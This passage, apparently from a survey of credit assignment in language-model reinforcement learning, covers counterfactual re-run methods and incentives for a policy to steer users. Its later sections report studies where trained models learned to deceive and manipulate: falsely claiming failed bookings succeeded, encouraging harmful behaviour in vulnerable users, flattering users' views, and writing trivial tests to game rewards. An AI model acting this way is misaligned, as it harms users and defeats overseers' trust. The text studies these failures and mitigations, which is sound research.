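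A baseline that uses only the draw removes only part of the luck. It can account for the tenth-best passage usually being worse than the first, whatever the query. But if the draw helps some queries and hurts others, its effects may average out across queries, and the baseline is then no better than one that ignores the draw. In such cases, separating the query's effect from the effect of luck can require re-running the episode with a different query and the same draw.

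Filtering the data can make a valid variable invalid. Suppose a training system discards every episode in which a search times out. In the remaining episodes, an outage means the policy did not search, so the service's status gives information about the action. Keeping the failed episodes avoids this problem and preserves evidence that searching sometimes fails.

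## Re-running an episode with one decision changed

Developers who can restart an episode from the middle can assign credit more directly than with a baseline, which compares the episode's score with an average over other episodes. They go back to one decision, replace it, run the episode to its end again from there, and credit the original decision with the difference between the two final scores.

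Both runs share all the text before the changed decision, including the prompt, earlier tool output and earlier user messages, so any offset this text adds to the reward cancels. Later text should be allowed to differ, because the decision may have caused the difference. But the comparison does not remove an unwarranted context interaction. If the reward model scores the bad answer to hostile prompt A above the good one, a re-run will credit the policy for giving the bad answer. Finding this error requires the opposite test, which keeps the response and changes the prompt.

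### Difference rewards and COMA

The idea comes from research on groups of agents that share one reward. For any single agent, the actions of all the others are context that it did not produce but that still affects its score. A difference reward subtracts what the team would have earned if agent i had taken some default action c_i:

D_i = G(a_i, a_others) − G(c_i, a_others)

Here G is the team's reward, and the other agents' actions stay the same. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual version, in which the default is the agent's absence. The result then measures what would have changed if the agent "had never existed" (*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, 2011).

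The subtraction removes much of the noise from the other agents. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* tested this on simulated agents that each choose a night to visit a bar. With the plain team reward, the agents took 1,250 weeks to learn the best arrangement in one version of the problem and 6,500 in another. The difference reward made learning 5 times faster in the first version and more than 30 times faster in the second.

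The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so an action that raises D_i raises the team's reward by the same amount, whatever the default. But according to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the signal is usually clearer when the default is an average over the agent's possible actions than when it is one fixed action.

COMA, the method of *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), uses such an average. A critic that sees every agent's action predicts the team's return Q, and agent i's advantage is

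Q(s, a_i, a_others) − Σ_{a′} π_i(a′|h_i) · Q(s, a′, a_others)

where s is the situation and h_i is what agent i has observed. The agents act at the same time, so given the situation, the others' actions are independent of agent i's, and the baseline may use them. COMA learned faster and performed better than other actor-critic methods at controlling units in the game StarCraft.

Neither part carries over directly to language models. A game unit has a short list of possible actions, but a language model has far too many possible messages to sum over. Language-model agents also usually take turns, so later messages respond to earlier ones, and holding the later ones fixed would leave out most of an earlier message's effect.

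### What the replacement is

The language-model methods keep the text before a decision and generate everything after it again. They differ in what they put in place of the decision, and this changes the quantity they measure. Suppose a search agent chooses between three actions:

| Action (how often) | Chance of success | Minus the policy's average | Minus the average of the other actions | Minus a default of answering from memory |
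|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise query (60%) | 0.70 | +0.11 | +0.28 | +0.50 |
| Vague query (30%) | 0.50 | −0.09 | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Answer from memory (10%) | 0.20 | −0.39 | −0.43 | 0 |

The third column is the ordinary advantage. *VinePPO* (2024) estimates it by sampling new continuations from the states before and after each step. It uses these continuations only for the estimate and trains the policy on the original episodes.

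The fourth column is what counterfactual rollout replay (CRR) estimates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, restore the state before an action, force a different action, let the policy continue, and subtract the new outcome from the original one. As they point out, this equals the advantage only if the replacement may repeat the original action. If the replacement comes from the policy with the original action a excluded, the policy's average is

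V = π(a) · Q(a) + (1 − π(a)) · M(a)

where Q(a) is the chance of success after a, and M(a) is the average over the other actions. Rearranging gives

Q(a) − M(a) = A(a) / (1 − π(a))

So CRR's measure has the same sign as the advantage but enlarges it more for common actions. This only doubles the expected update when there are two possible actions, but it can change the update's direction when there are three or more, because M(a) depends on the action taken and so is not a valid baseline. If the vague query succeeded 65% of the time, it would be slightly better than the policy's average of 63.5%. Its CRR credit would be +0.02, but the average credit over all three actions would be +0.06, so the expected update would lower the vague query's logit instead of raising it.

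The last column compares every action with one fixed default. All three numbers are 0.39 higher than the advantage, so the ranking and the expected policy gradient are unchanged. But they measure the value of searching at all, and even the vague query gets positive credit.

### Branching from a saved sandbox

Li and colleagues tested CRR on software repair, where an agent reads files, edits code and runs tests in a sandbox that the training system can save and restore. The reward is 1 if the final patch passes hidden tests and 0 otherwise. CRR re-runs up to four decisions per episode, favouring those where the policy was uncertain and those that change files. All other decisions are credited in the usual way, with the episode's reward minus the group's average.

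A 14-billion-parameter model trained with CRR solved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% after GRPO training. CRR used 321 GPU-hours and GRPO used 188, but extending GRPO training to 321 GPU-hours raised its score only to 36.7%.

Branching also produces extra successful episodes, which could explain the gain even if credit assignment did not improve. To check this, the researchers trained another model on the alternative episode whenever it scored higher than the original. With 48 GPU-hours each, this model solved 34.4% of tasks, compared with 33.3% for GRPO and 36.2% for CRR, so most of CRR's advantage came from how it used the branches. The gain also depends on restoration taking little compute. In a single-seed test with the same budget, CRR's score fell to 34.8% when saving and replaying took twice as much compute, and to 33.2%, slightly below GRPO, when they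 took four times as much.

### Replacing one message in a team

C3 (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *The Trace Is the State*) applies the same approach to teams of language models. It samples several messages from the policy at one point in a conversation between agents, lets the later agents respond to each, and compares each message's average reward with that of the others. The sampled messages may repeat, so C3 estimates the ordinary advantage.

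An alternative is to delete the message, as difference rewards do. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting error is the same for every message at that point and that more re-runs do not shrink it. Like a prompt offset, it leaves the ranking there unchanged but distorts comparisons between different points or agents. They measured the error at 150 points in a three-agent maths team. Where the planner's message strongly influenced the answer and the sampled messages differed in value, the error's absolute value averaged 0.20, with rewards of 0 or 1. Its sign varied because deleting the plan helped about as often as it hurt.

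Re-running every alternative takes less computation than running separate episodes, because the text before the change is reused. Two plans with four solutions each require ten messages, while eight separate episodes of a two-agent team require sixteen. With answers limited to 512 tokens, a team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of MATH500 problems, compared with 74.5% for a team trained with the same episode-level credit for every message and 69.3% for one trained with a critic. But with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team solved 88.5% and the C3 team only 89.5%, so much of the gain at the shorter limit probably came from learning to finish within 512 tokens.

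Re-runs also give little information about messages that hardly affect the outcome. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each opening message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the messages similarly. The rank correlation was 0.64 for a two-agent team and 0.01 for a ten-agent team, whose first agent only restates the problem. The noise was about twice as large in the ten-agent team, but the bigger change was that the true differences between messages had almost vanished.

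### Giving both runs the same luck

In CRR, the original run and the re-run sample their later tokens independently. Two equally good queries can therefore get different rewards if one run happens to stop early or phrase its answer badly. Surio and colleagues reduce this noise with TWICE (twin-world credit estimation), which reuses the original run's random numbers after the changed decision.

A language model can sample a token by dividing the logits by the temperature, adding a random number to each, and choosing the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with its usual probability. If the tools are deterministic, re-running an episode with the same random numbers produces the same text. TWICE draws a new query with fresh random numbers, then reuses the original ones for the rest of the episode. If the new query barely changes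 the probabilities of later tokens, the re-run will usually repeat the original text.

As Sakib does with shared tool faults, TWICE ties each random number to its use, in this case a particular turn, line and position in the line. When Surio and colleagues drew the numbers from a single running sequence instead, the correlation between the two runs' outcomes fell from 0.57 to 0.29.

Let U be the original outcome and U′ the outcome of the re-run. Taken separately, each run is an ordinary sample from the policy, so the expected difference is

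E[U − U′] = E[U] − E[U′] = Q(s,y) − V(s) = A(s,y)

for a decision y made after the text s. This holds however strongly the two outcomes are correlated, because the expectation of a difference depends only on the two separate averages. The replacement may repeat y, in which case the difference is zero. The correlation matters for the variance:

Var(U − U′) = Var(U) + Var(U′) − 2·Cov(U,U′) = (1 − ρ) · [Var(U) + Var(U′)]

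Here ρ is 2·Cov(U,U′) divided by the sum of the two variances, which is the ordinary correlation when the variances are equal.

Suppose the original query succeeds 55% of the time and the replacement 45%. With independent runs, the variance of the difference is 0.495. The better query wins 30% of the comparisons, the worse one wins 20%, and the rest are ties. With ρ = 0.57, the variance falls to 0.21, and the better query wins 16% of the comparisons and the worse one 6%. Most comparisons are now ties and give no credit, but the better query wins a larger share of the rest.

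Surio and colleagues also save tokens by branching more often where the outcomes are likely to differ and the re-run uses few tokens. Dividing each difference by the probability of branching keeps the estimate unbiased. They then add this credit to GRPO's usual advantage for the whole episode.

They trained search agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. The first two result columns show average accuracy:

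| Method | 3B model | 7B model | Credit with the wrong sign (3B) | Generated tokens, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 42.0% | 31.8% | 1.0 |
| CRR | 40.3% | 44.3% | 21.7% | 1.7 |
| VinePPO | 40.8% | 44.8% | 18.6% | 3.2 |
| TWICE | 42.7% | 46.5% | 6.9% | 1.7 |

TWICE gained 5.3 points over GRPO with the smaller model and 4.5 with the larger. Sharing random numbers accounts for only part of the gain. The 3B model still averaged 41.2% with independent random numbers and the same rule for choosing where to branch. The best competing method, which compares branches of a search tree, reached 41.0% with no more tokens than GRPO.

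The wrong-sign figures come from 1,036 decisions. The researchers estimated each decision's true advantage from 128 runs and ignored advantages smaller than 0.05. The figures overstate the improvement somewhat, because a tie doesn't count as wrong. Among the pairs used in training, TWICE tied in 71% of cases, had the wrong sign in 7% and had the right sign in 22%, compared with 48%, 22% and 30% for CRR. When the credit wasn't zero, however, TWICE was right about three quarters of the time, compared with 58% for CRR.

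TWICE needs tools that give the same output for the same input. A search engine over a fixed collection does this, but with live web search the training system must cache the results. When Surio and colleagues randomly replaced 30% of the retrieved passages, the correlation dropped to 0.36, though TWICE still led CRR by 1.7 points. Random tool output weakens the noise reduction but doesn't bias the credit, as long as both runs draw it from the same distribution.

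### Skill and luck in a single episode

TWICE changes one decision at a time. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* also considers changing several together. It tests whether a method can separate skill from luck using the problem described earlier, in which the first action leads to either a task of skill or a coin toss. The policy picks every action at random, and the last action decides the reward only in the task of skill.

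Take an episode that chose the task of skill, got the last action right and earned 1. If the method redraws only the first action, the average reward falls to 0.75, because half the redraws lead to the coin toss. Redrawing only the last action lowers it to 0.5, and so does redrawing both. Changing one action at a time would therefore give credits of 0.25 and 0.5, which add up to more than the total drop of 0.5. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over the order in which the actions change:

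first action: ½ · (0.25 + 0) = 0.125

last action: ½ · (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.375

In episodes that chose the coin toss, both credits average zero over the two results of the toss. The paper argues that a good method should give the first action more credit in the skilful episode than in the lucky one, and of the methods it compares, only its own does. But the ordinary advantage of the first action is correctly zero in both episodes, because a policy that plays at random earns 0.5 on average whichever branch it takes. If the last action in the skilful episode had been wrong, the first would have received −0.125, so its Shapley credit also averages zero. The test therefore shows which method best explains a single episode, but not which one gives the correct expected update.

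The replacement policy can be the policy itself, an older version of it or a random one, and this choice changes the credits. Unlike TWICE, the method draws fresh randomness as soon as the altered episode reaches a different state. The experiments covered only small problems with a limited set of states.

### Predicting the outcome instead

Re-running episodes takes a lot of compute, so several methods use a model to estimate what would have happened. In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) replace one calculation in a finished solution with a placeholder, keep the rest of the text, and measure how much this lowers the probability the policy assigns to its original answer. Calculations whose removal lowers it more get a larger share of the update. This improved accuracy on school maths problems by 0.8 to 1.1 points across three small models, and reversing the weights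 lowered accuracy, but the final gain was statistically significant for only one of the three models. The method also doesn't show whether the policy would have reached the answer another way, because the policy never generates a new solution after the change.

HCAPO, from *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), keeps the whole recorded episode and assigns credit in hindsight. The policy model itself is given the episode's outcome and estimates how likely each action was in light of it. The paper acknowledges that small models may make these estimates poorly, and that a prompt containing the outcome differs from anything the policy receives when it acts.

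*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) compared credit estimates with actual re-runs in a text-based game of household tasks. Within each episode, the ranking of decisions by a version of HCAPO's credit had a median correlation of only 0.02 with the ranking from re-runs, compared with 0.11 for a 72-billion-parameter model acting as a judge. These figures are probably too low, because the re-runs were also noisy, with only three continuations per action. Even with sixteen continuations, the rankings of the 172 decisions from two independent sets of re-runs had a correlation of just 0.33, although the sizes of their estimates correlated at 0.74.

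Chen and colleagues provide better evidence for re-running, using sixteen new continuations per message as the reference. C3's ranking from four continuations correlated with the reference at 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two sets of sixteen. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached 0.29, and training it on two or four times as much data did not close the gap. The critic was a small model trained on 400 decision points. A larger one might do better, but it would still have to predict differences that re-running measures directly.

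Better credit estimates do not always lead to better decisions. Zhang took 30 failed episodes and used HCAPO-style scores to choose which step to change. Replacing the action at that step with the best-performing alternative raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the original action. But this gain was only 3.3 points larger than the gain from doing the same at a randomly chosen step, a difference that could easily be chance.

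### What a re-run has to restore

A re-run measures the effect of a decision only if it starts from the same situation. Chen and colleagues require the system to record everything that affects the rest of the episode, or to draw it again from the same distribution. A hidden influence that the system neither records nor redraws can bias the result. A sandbox can restore files, but it can't unsend an email or undo a change to an outside database.

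*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that even feeding the saved text prefix back into a model can produce an internal state slightly different from the original run's. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting error as close to zero on average, so it should mostly add noise. Repeating the same action several times shows how large that noise is.

Real users are harder to restore than files. If a chatbot's answer changes, someone has to write a new reply, usually a simulated user in training. The result of the re-run therefore depends partly on a model's guess about how a real user would have replied.

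Logs of real conversations don't need a simulated user, but they contain only one reply to each answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* proves that text, actions and rewards may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt, if something outside the log influenced both the action and the outcome. This can't happen when the log contains everything the policy read, because the only other influence on the action is random sampling. Averaging over many episodes with the same opening text would then give the correct advantage, but real conversations rarely share more than their first few words.

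## When the policy can influence the context

A chatbot's user often reacts to what the chatbot just wrote. Training should still mask the user's message, but it is harder to decide how much the message should count in the reward. The policy has earned credit for part of the message's effect on the score, but another part may reward the policy for steering the user.

Suppose a user asks whether a household budget is sound, and the budget contains a mistake. The policy can correct the mistake politely, correct it curtly, or assure the user that all is well. The user replies, and the policy ends with a closing message that is always equally good. The reward model scores the whole exchange. It gives 2 points for a correct first answer and 1 for a false reassurance, and adds 5 if the user's reply sounds pleased:

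| First answer | Points for its own words | Users pleased | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite correction | 2 | 60% | 5 |
| Curt correction | 2 | 20% | 3 |
| False reassurance | 1 | 100% | 6 |

Suppose a policy writes only corrections, half of them polite and half curt. The average score is 4, and subtracting it gives polite answers an average advantage of +1 and curt ones −1. If the baseline is instead the average score for each kind of user reply, every advantage is zero, because conversations with a pleased reply always score 7 and those with an annoyed reply always score 2. Polite answers score higher on average because they please more users, and this baseline removes that difference. The reply depends on the first answer, so it is not a valid input to that answer's baseline.

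Leaving the reply in the score causes the opposite problem. Once the policy also tries false reassurance, that answer scores highest. With a KL penalty of β = 1 and a reference model that gives all three answers equally often, the optimal policy falsely reassures the user 71% of the time. The advantages for a policy that gives the three answers equally often are:

| What the training signal counts | Polite | Curt | False reassurance |
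|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | +0.33 | −1.67 | +1.33 |
| The whole conversation, minus the average for the user's reply | +0.33 | +0.11 | −0.44 |
| Only the first answer's own words | +0.33 | +0.33 | −0.67 |
| The whole conversation, but a pleased reply counts only after a correct answer | +2 | 0 | −2 |

The last row is presumably what the developer wants. No baseline can produce it from the scores alone, because someone has to decide to count a user's pleasure at a polite correction but not at a falsehood.

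### Where the incentive comes from

A recommender system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that their clicks become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. A learner can have an incentive to cause such a shift without acting on it. If training credits each output only with its immediate result, the learner may never learn to raise its score by changing its audience.

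They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. Agents trained only on their immediate reward defected, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, although the reward for each step had not changed. In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests drift faster and further.

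The argument requires that outputs affect later inputs, that the learner performs better on some inputs than others, and that something in the process selects for later performance. That selection can happen outside the training algorithm. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot whose reinforcement learning uses fixed conversation histories and rewards only the next response. But the developers tested new versions on live users for a week at a time and measured how often and how much people used the chatbot. They adopted GRPO partly because it increased engagement. This testing and selection is also an outer loop, though a weak one, because there were only 15 versions in 16 months.

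Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the person who supplies the reward. Let θ_t be that person's state of mind at step t, including beliefs, moods and preferences. If the person judges each step as it happens, training maximises

Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

and the policy's actions can change θ. In their example, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once they have won him over, he rates them at +100. Over three or more steps, the policy with the highest total always shows Bob conspiracy theories.

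One theorem covers a simple case with no randomness, in which a person has two possible states of mind and a single action moves them permanently from the first to the second. If the long-run average reward after the change can exceed the best available without it, every optimal policy makes the change, provided the horizon is long enough. The theorem does not show that training will find an optimal policy. It also defines influence relative to a policy that does nothing, which is hard to specify for a chatbot that has just been asked a question.

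Freezing the reward model does not remove the incentive to influence the user if the user's replies are part of its input, because a user whose mind has changed writes different text. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including judging everything by the person's initial preferences, by their final ones, or only by changes that every version of the person would accept. Each objective either left some incentive for undesirable influence or was so restrictive that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy.

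### Training on simulated users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a policy would find harmful strategies by itself. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The 128,000 opening prompts covered four kinds of conversation:

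| Conversation | Turns | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk with a user drawn to harmful behaviour | 1 | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails out of the user's sight | 2 | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | 2 | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree with even the most extreme views |

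The original model almost always behaved well, except for some of its advice and a tendency to agree with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

The advice task shows most directly how a policy can gain by changing what users do. Users who took the harmful step had a good experience, which could raise their ratings of the policy's later messages. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

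In the first experiments, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. In a later version of the therapy task, only some users approved of encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. Background details in the prompt made the first group seem gullible or dependent and the second group independent. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the first group, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising the others appropriately. It also learned this when the prompts did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

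The other 98% of users do not cancel out this small group's effect on training, because the policy can answer different prompts differently. The user's background changes which answer earns more reward, so this is a context interaction, and per-prompt baselines do not remove it. The resulting behavior is also hard to detect with general tests. With 2% vulnerable users, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

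Neither of the two main mitigations was reliable. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce harm in the therapy task, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved benchmark scores, which could give false reassurance. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but none of the four versions the researchers tried was best on every task. In the booking task, this filter stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking instead.

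No real users took part. Two of the four tasks involved only a single response, so they show a policy learning to win approval but not to shape later messages. Exploratory runs of up to ten turns did not produce noticeably more harm than runs of one or two turns, because training was too unstable. The experiments are therefore good evidence that approval is a dangerous reward, but much weaker evidence about steering over long conversations.

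### Conversations as training data since 2024

Recent work trains policies on whole conversations, often rewarding task success instead of approval. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a user simulator and then freezes it. For each task, the policy holds a group of conversations with the simulator, and GRPO compares their task rewards. Freezing the simulator prevents lasting changes to the simulated user, but the policy can still steer it within a conversation.

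Simulated users can also react differently from people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that human users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. In conversations with human users, sycophancy on one side tended to increase it on the other. But when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so in its next turn. A policy trained on simulated users may therefore learn ways of influencing them that do not work on people, or fail to learn ways that do.

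Multi-turn sycophancy remains common. *FIGS* (2026) tested three assistants with three user simulators of increasing strength. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed in 38–42% of scenarios, GLM 5.3 in 57–64% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 67–72%, and the choice of simulator had no clear effect. Failure rates on the benchmark's other main measure rose steeply with stronger simulators, so robustness to them on one measure doesn't guarantee it on another. Because these tests used finished assistants, they do not show how much of the sycophancy came from multi-turn training.

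The harm may also build up over a conversation. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that encourage emotional attachment, cites a Bayesian model in which sustained sycophancy can lead even an ideally rational user into delusion. In that model, neither preventing hallucinations nor warning users about sycophancy is enough to prevent this.

Evidence from real users is harder to interpret. The reward model in *CharacterFlywheel* preferred the chatbot's twelfth version to its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In the live test, active users used the new version 2.9% less. The developers concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model, and now treat win rates above 65% as a warning. The drop in use exposed the problem here, but engagement would be a poor test for manipulation because a manipulative chatbot might well increase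 it.

### Rewarding one response at a time

The simplest remedy is to score each response before the user replies and train on that score alone. The policy then gets no credit for what the user writes later. In the budget example, the advantages then depend only on the first answer's own words. False reassurance scores worse than either correction, but the curt correction scores as well as the polite one.

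Scoring responses one at a time still leaves some incentives to influence people. The therapy and political tasks of Williams and colleagues had only one response each, and the policy still learned to exploit the user's approval. A short horizon can even make influence more attractive. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later. A recommender trained only on the next click should choose it, while one trained over a longer period could learn to avoid it.

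Selection in an outer loop can also bring the incentive back. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence mostly benefited whichever learner came next. The rotation worked in their simple tests but not in the news recommender.

### Excluding influence through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the long horizon but block one way of earning reward. The developer marks part of the situation, such as the user's preferences, as delicate. Call this part Z. Training scores an action a as if Z had developed the way it would have after some default action ā:

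U(a, Z_ā) instead of U(a, Z_a)

Z_ā does not depend on a, so the policy gains nothing by changing Z. It can still respond when something else changes Z. In one of the paper's examples, an agent could reach an ice-cream cone before it melts by pushing a person off the short path into a river. With the path-specific objective, the agent takes the long way round, but it uses the short path if the person is already in the river.

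The researchers also tested the method in a recommender simulation based on one by Krueger and colleagues. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. It did not stop the drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they were shown. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the policy's unintended effects on the user are harmless.

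For a chatbot, the main difficulty is estimating Z_ā, which requires working out how the user would have replied if their state of mind had followed the default course. Beyond a single step, experiments cannot determine this without further assumptions, so in practice the method needs a good simulator of the user.

The developer also has to choose Z well. If Z is the user's whole reaction in the budget example, a pleased reply becomes equally likely after every answer, and the policy again gets no credit for politeness. Treating only the user's belief about the budget as delicate could be worse. By default, the user thinks the budget is sound, so the imagined user would keep believing that whatever the policy wrote, and would probably find corrections annoying and reassurance pleasant.

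### A judge who does not see the reaction

Another option is to reward a response for its expected consequences instead of its actual ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train each step to maximise

r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must not base this estimate on what actually happened next. Under this objective, they prove, the policy has no incentive to control later states or later rewards. It does still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

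In the budget example, a judge who knows about the mistake and predicts how useful each answer will be could give scores of 5, 3 and 1, which produce the advantages the developer wants. A judge who predicts how pleased the user will be would give 5, 3 and 6, and the policy would learn false reassurance again. Hiding the user's reply from the judge is therefore not enough if the judge predicts the user's pleasure instead of the answer's usefulness.

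One of the *MONA* experiments has a similar structure, although none of them involved users. A language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. With the MONA objective, the measured reward was lower, but the code did much better on separate, high-quality tests. In another experiment, multi-step reward hacking could return when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes.

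The method limits the policy to strategies whose value the overseer can foresee, so it can also rule out good strategies that nobody anticipated. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They also point out that the method cannot fix sycophancy within a single response, because a judge who prefers flattery will reward it immediately.

### The case for crediting later turns

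A clarifying question often makes a response look less helpful until the user has answered it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score a response m_j by how the rest of the conversation is likely to go:

MR(m_j) = E[R*(whole conversation | g)]

g is the user's goal, and the average is over continuations with a simulated user. R* combines task success, a penalty for length, and a language model's rating of qualities such as engagement. In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words but left several details open. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred a program that looked complete but relied on guesses. The multi-turn reward was much higher for a response that first asked about the details, and that conversation ended with a correct program.

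Training on this reward improved results in simulated conversations on three tasks:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Same model, prompted to ask questions | Trained on multi-turn rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing, similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding, pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Hard maths problems, accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

In a study where 201 people wrote documents with one of the three assistants, the trained model raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. One participant complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", so crediting later turns need not make a model more agreeable. But the training also made the model ask too many questions. On a separate benchmark, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but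 answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

Unlike Williams and colleagues, Wu and colleagues base most of the task score on comparing the final result with a reference solution or running tests, and a pleased user cannot change that part of the score. If the final score in the budget example depended on whether the mistake had been corrected, false reassurance would earn little reward. But many conversations, such as those about someone's personal troubles, have no reference solution.

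Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, identify another problem with training on single responses. The conversation histories usually come from an older model, so the policy never learns to continue from its own earlier answers. Their method, REFUEL, samples two responses y and y′ at the same point, completes both conversations with a simulated user, and minimises

[(1/η) · (log[π(y|s)/π_t(y|s)] − log[π(y′|s)/π_t(y′|s)]) − (r − r′)]²

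Here s is the conversation so far, π_t is the current policy, η controls the size of the update, and r and r′ are the final scores. As in other re-runs, the offset from the shared text cancels in r − r′, but the difference still reflects how each response affected the user.

Over five turns, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its original version in 56.6% of comparisons on average. The best method that trained only the last response in the policy's own conversations reached 54.2%.

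A second experiment fixed the user's questions in advance, so the policy's answers could not influence them. REFUEL still scored higher, with 79.6% against 73.4% on one dataset and 82.8% against 80.2% on another. Some of the benefit of multi-turn training therefore comes from learning to write answers that the policy's own later answers can build on, rather than from influencing the user. Fixed questions preserve this benefit and remove the incentive to steer what the user asks next, but they cannot teach a policy to ask for clarification, because the user's next message is already fixed.

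## Choosing what the reward model reads, and testing it

Developers can choose how much of the user's text the reward model reads. If it reads only the response, the prompt can't change how a given response scores. But the reward model then lacks the information it needs to judge whether the response answers the question, is correct, or was justified in refusing.

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a proof that contains a mistake. The policy can point out the mistake or praise the proof. A reward model that reads the whole prompt scores both responses, first under the original prompt and then under two altered ones:

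| Prompt | Pointing out a mistake | Praising the proof | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof with a mistake | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Same proof, and the user claims to be a professor | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Same proof with the mistake corrected | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The user's title should not affect the reward model's scores, but it shrinks the gap from 1.5 to 0.5. Correcting the proof should reverse the gap, because there is no longer a mistake to point out, but the gap hardly changes.

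### Hiding all or part of the prompt

A response-only reward r(y) gives a response the same score under every prompt, so every context interaction is zero:

[r(y) − r(y′)] − [r(y) − r(y′)] = 0

In the example, scoring only the response removes the effect of the user's title. It also prevents the reward model from reliably scoring responses to the corrected proof, because no response-only score can rank criticism above praise for one proof and below it for another. A useful score requires understanding the prompt, which *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) gives as a reason for building reward models from large language models.

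Hiding the prompt from the reward model doesn't remove the prompt offset, which is the policy's average reward on a prompt. The policy writes different responses to different prompts, so this average can still vary between prompts. A response can also repeat what the developer tried to hide, for instance by opening with "As a professor, you will know".

Hiding only the text that should not affect the answer is often better. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tests models on harmful requests with an added suffix that pressures the model. The judge reads the original request and the answer but not the suffix. Hiding the suffix is easy when researchers wrote it and know where it begins, but in real messages one sentence can contain both pressure and information. "I'm a nurse, so just tell me the dose" pressures the model to answer, but the user's job may also change which answer is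 right.

Another option is to keep the question but narrow the judge's task. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge receives the user's question, the response and a single rubric item, and is instructed to assess only that item and ignore style unless the item requires it. The question can still sway the judge, but in fewer ways than when the judge rates overall quality.

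### Separate labels for the request and the response

In safety labelling, some judgements need the prompt and others don't. "Mix them in equal parts" is harmless advice about flour and sugar but dangerous advice about some cleaning products, so a labeller needs the prompt to judge whether it is harmful. A labeller can usually tell from the response alone whether it contains a refusal.

BeaverTails, a 2023 safety dataset, labels whether a question and answer are harmful when taken together, but it treats unnecessary and justified refusals as equally safe. WildGuard, a 2024 moderation model, separately labels harm in the prompt, harm in the response, and refusal. GuardReasoner-8B, a more recent classifier, also has separate outputs for refusal and harm in the response, and *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) uses both in its measurements.

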